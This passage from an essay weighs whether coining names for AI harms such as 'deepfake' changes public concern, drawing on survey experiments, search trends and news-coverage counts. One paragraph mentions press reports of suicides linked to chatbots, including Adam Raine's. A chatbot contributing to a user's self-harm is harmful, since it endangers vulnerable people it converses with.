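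Participants have also heard about the subject before. By 2020, when Ternovski and colleagues ran their experiments, American news sites had published thousands of stories about deepfakes. If both groups have already read ten frightening stories, the group that reads an eleventh will differ less from the control group than if no one had heard of the problem. An experiment measures only the effect of the extra exposure, so it can miss a large effect that earlier coverage has already had.

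Most experiments also measure only a single exposure, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that cumulative effects could be larger. Even a small shift matters across a country, since one percent of American adults is more than two million people.

### What surveys can miss

Campaigners can reply that a name is meant to get a harm into the news and onto the short list of problems that voters and politicians treat as urgent, not to change what people think when an interviewer asks. A survey raises the subject with everyone, including people who would never have thought about it, so it can't measure whether a name would have made them think of it.

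There is plenty of room for that kind of effect. In June 2025, the organisation behind part of Trippenbach and colleagues' research surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Roughly six in ten were worried about AI's effect on relationships, and almost as many about its effect on jobs. But people ranked AI itself as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. A majority can therefore support action without pressing anyone to take it. Switzerland, for example, has rejected a specific law on deepfakes despite the public support that Vogler and colleagues found.

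The best evidence that news coverage can raise the importance of AI policy to the public comes from internet searches. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, an international summit on AI safety, and the 2023 statement in which leading researchers compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine.

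Searches measure curiosity rather than demand for laws, and the timing can't prove that the suicide stories caused the rise. Still, the contrast suggests that alarming language isn't enough. "Extinction" is a very alarming word, and it had prominent backers and heavy coverage. The stories that seem to have increased searches had a named boy, grieving parents and a lawsuit, and they didn't need a new name for what had happened to him.

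A new word can accompany a great deal of attention, as "deepfake" did. In March 2021, Ternovski and colleagues searched for the word on five popular American news sites and found about 11,700 results, 62.5% of which contained a word such as "threat", "danger" or "risk". These counts are approximate because the search also returned irrelevant pages. At the time, experiments had found that political deepfakes were no more persuasive than written falsehoods, so the evidence of political harm did not yet support the level of concern in the coverage.

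The word "deepfake" may have helped, since it gave editors a short, strange term for a complicated technique. But the videos were also striking. A deepfake in which the comedian Jordan Peele impersonated Barack Obama had more than 8.4 million views, and people would have shared it under almost any name. Congress also passed two laws that ordered research into deepfakes, and the title of one refers only to "generative adversarial networks", the technique behind many early examples.

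A better test would track how the public responds when news outlets change the name they use. *The Guardian* changed its climate terms in 2019, so researchers could compare its readers before and after the switch with those of a paper that kept the old terms. But readers choose their newspapers, and the paper may have changed its reporting as well as its words. A more convincing study would ask a group of local newspapers to use one name for image abuse in some randomly chosen months and another in the rest, without changing how many stories they publish. Researchers could then track local searches, letters to representatives and calls to helplines. Nobody seems to have tried this with the name of an AI harm.
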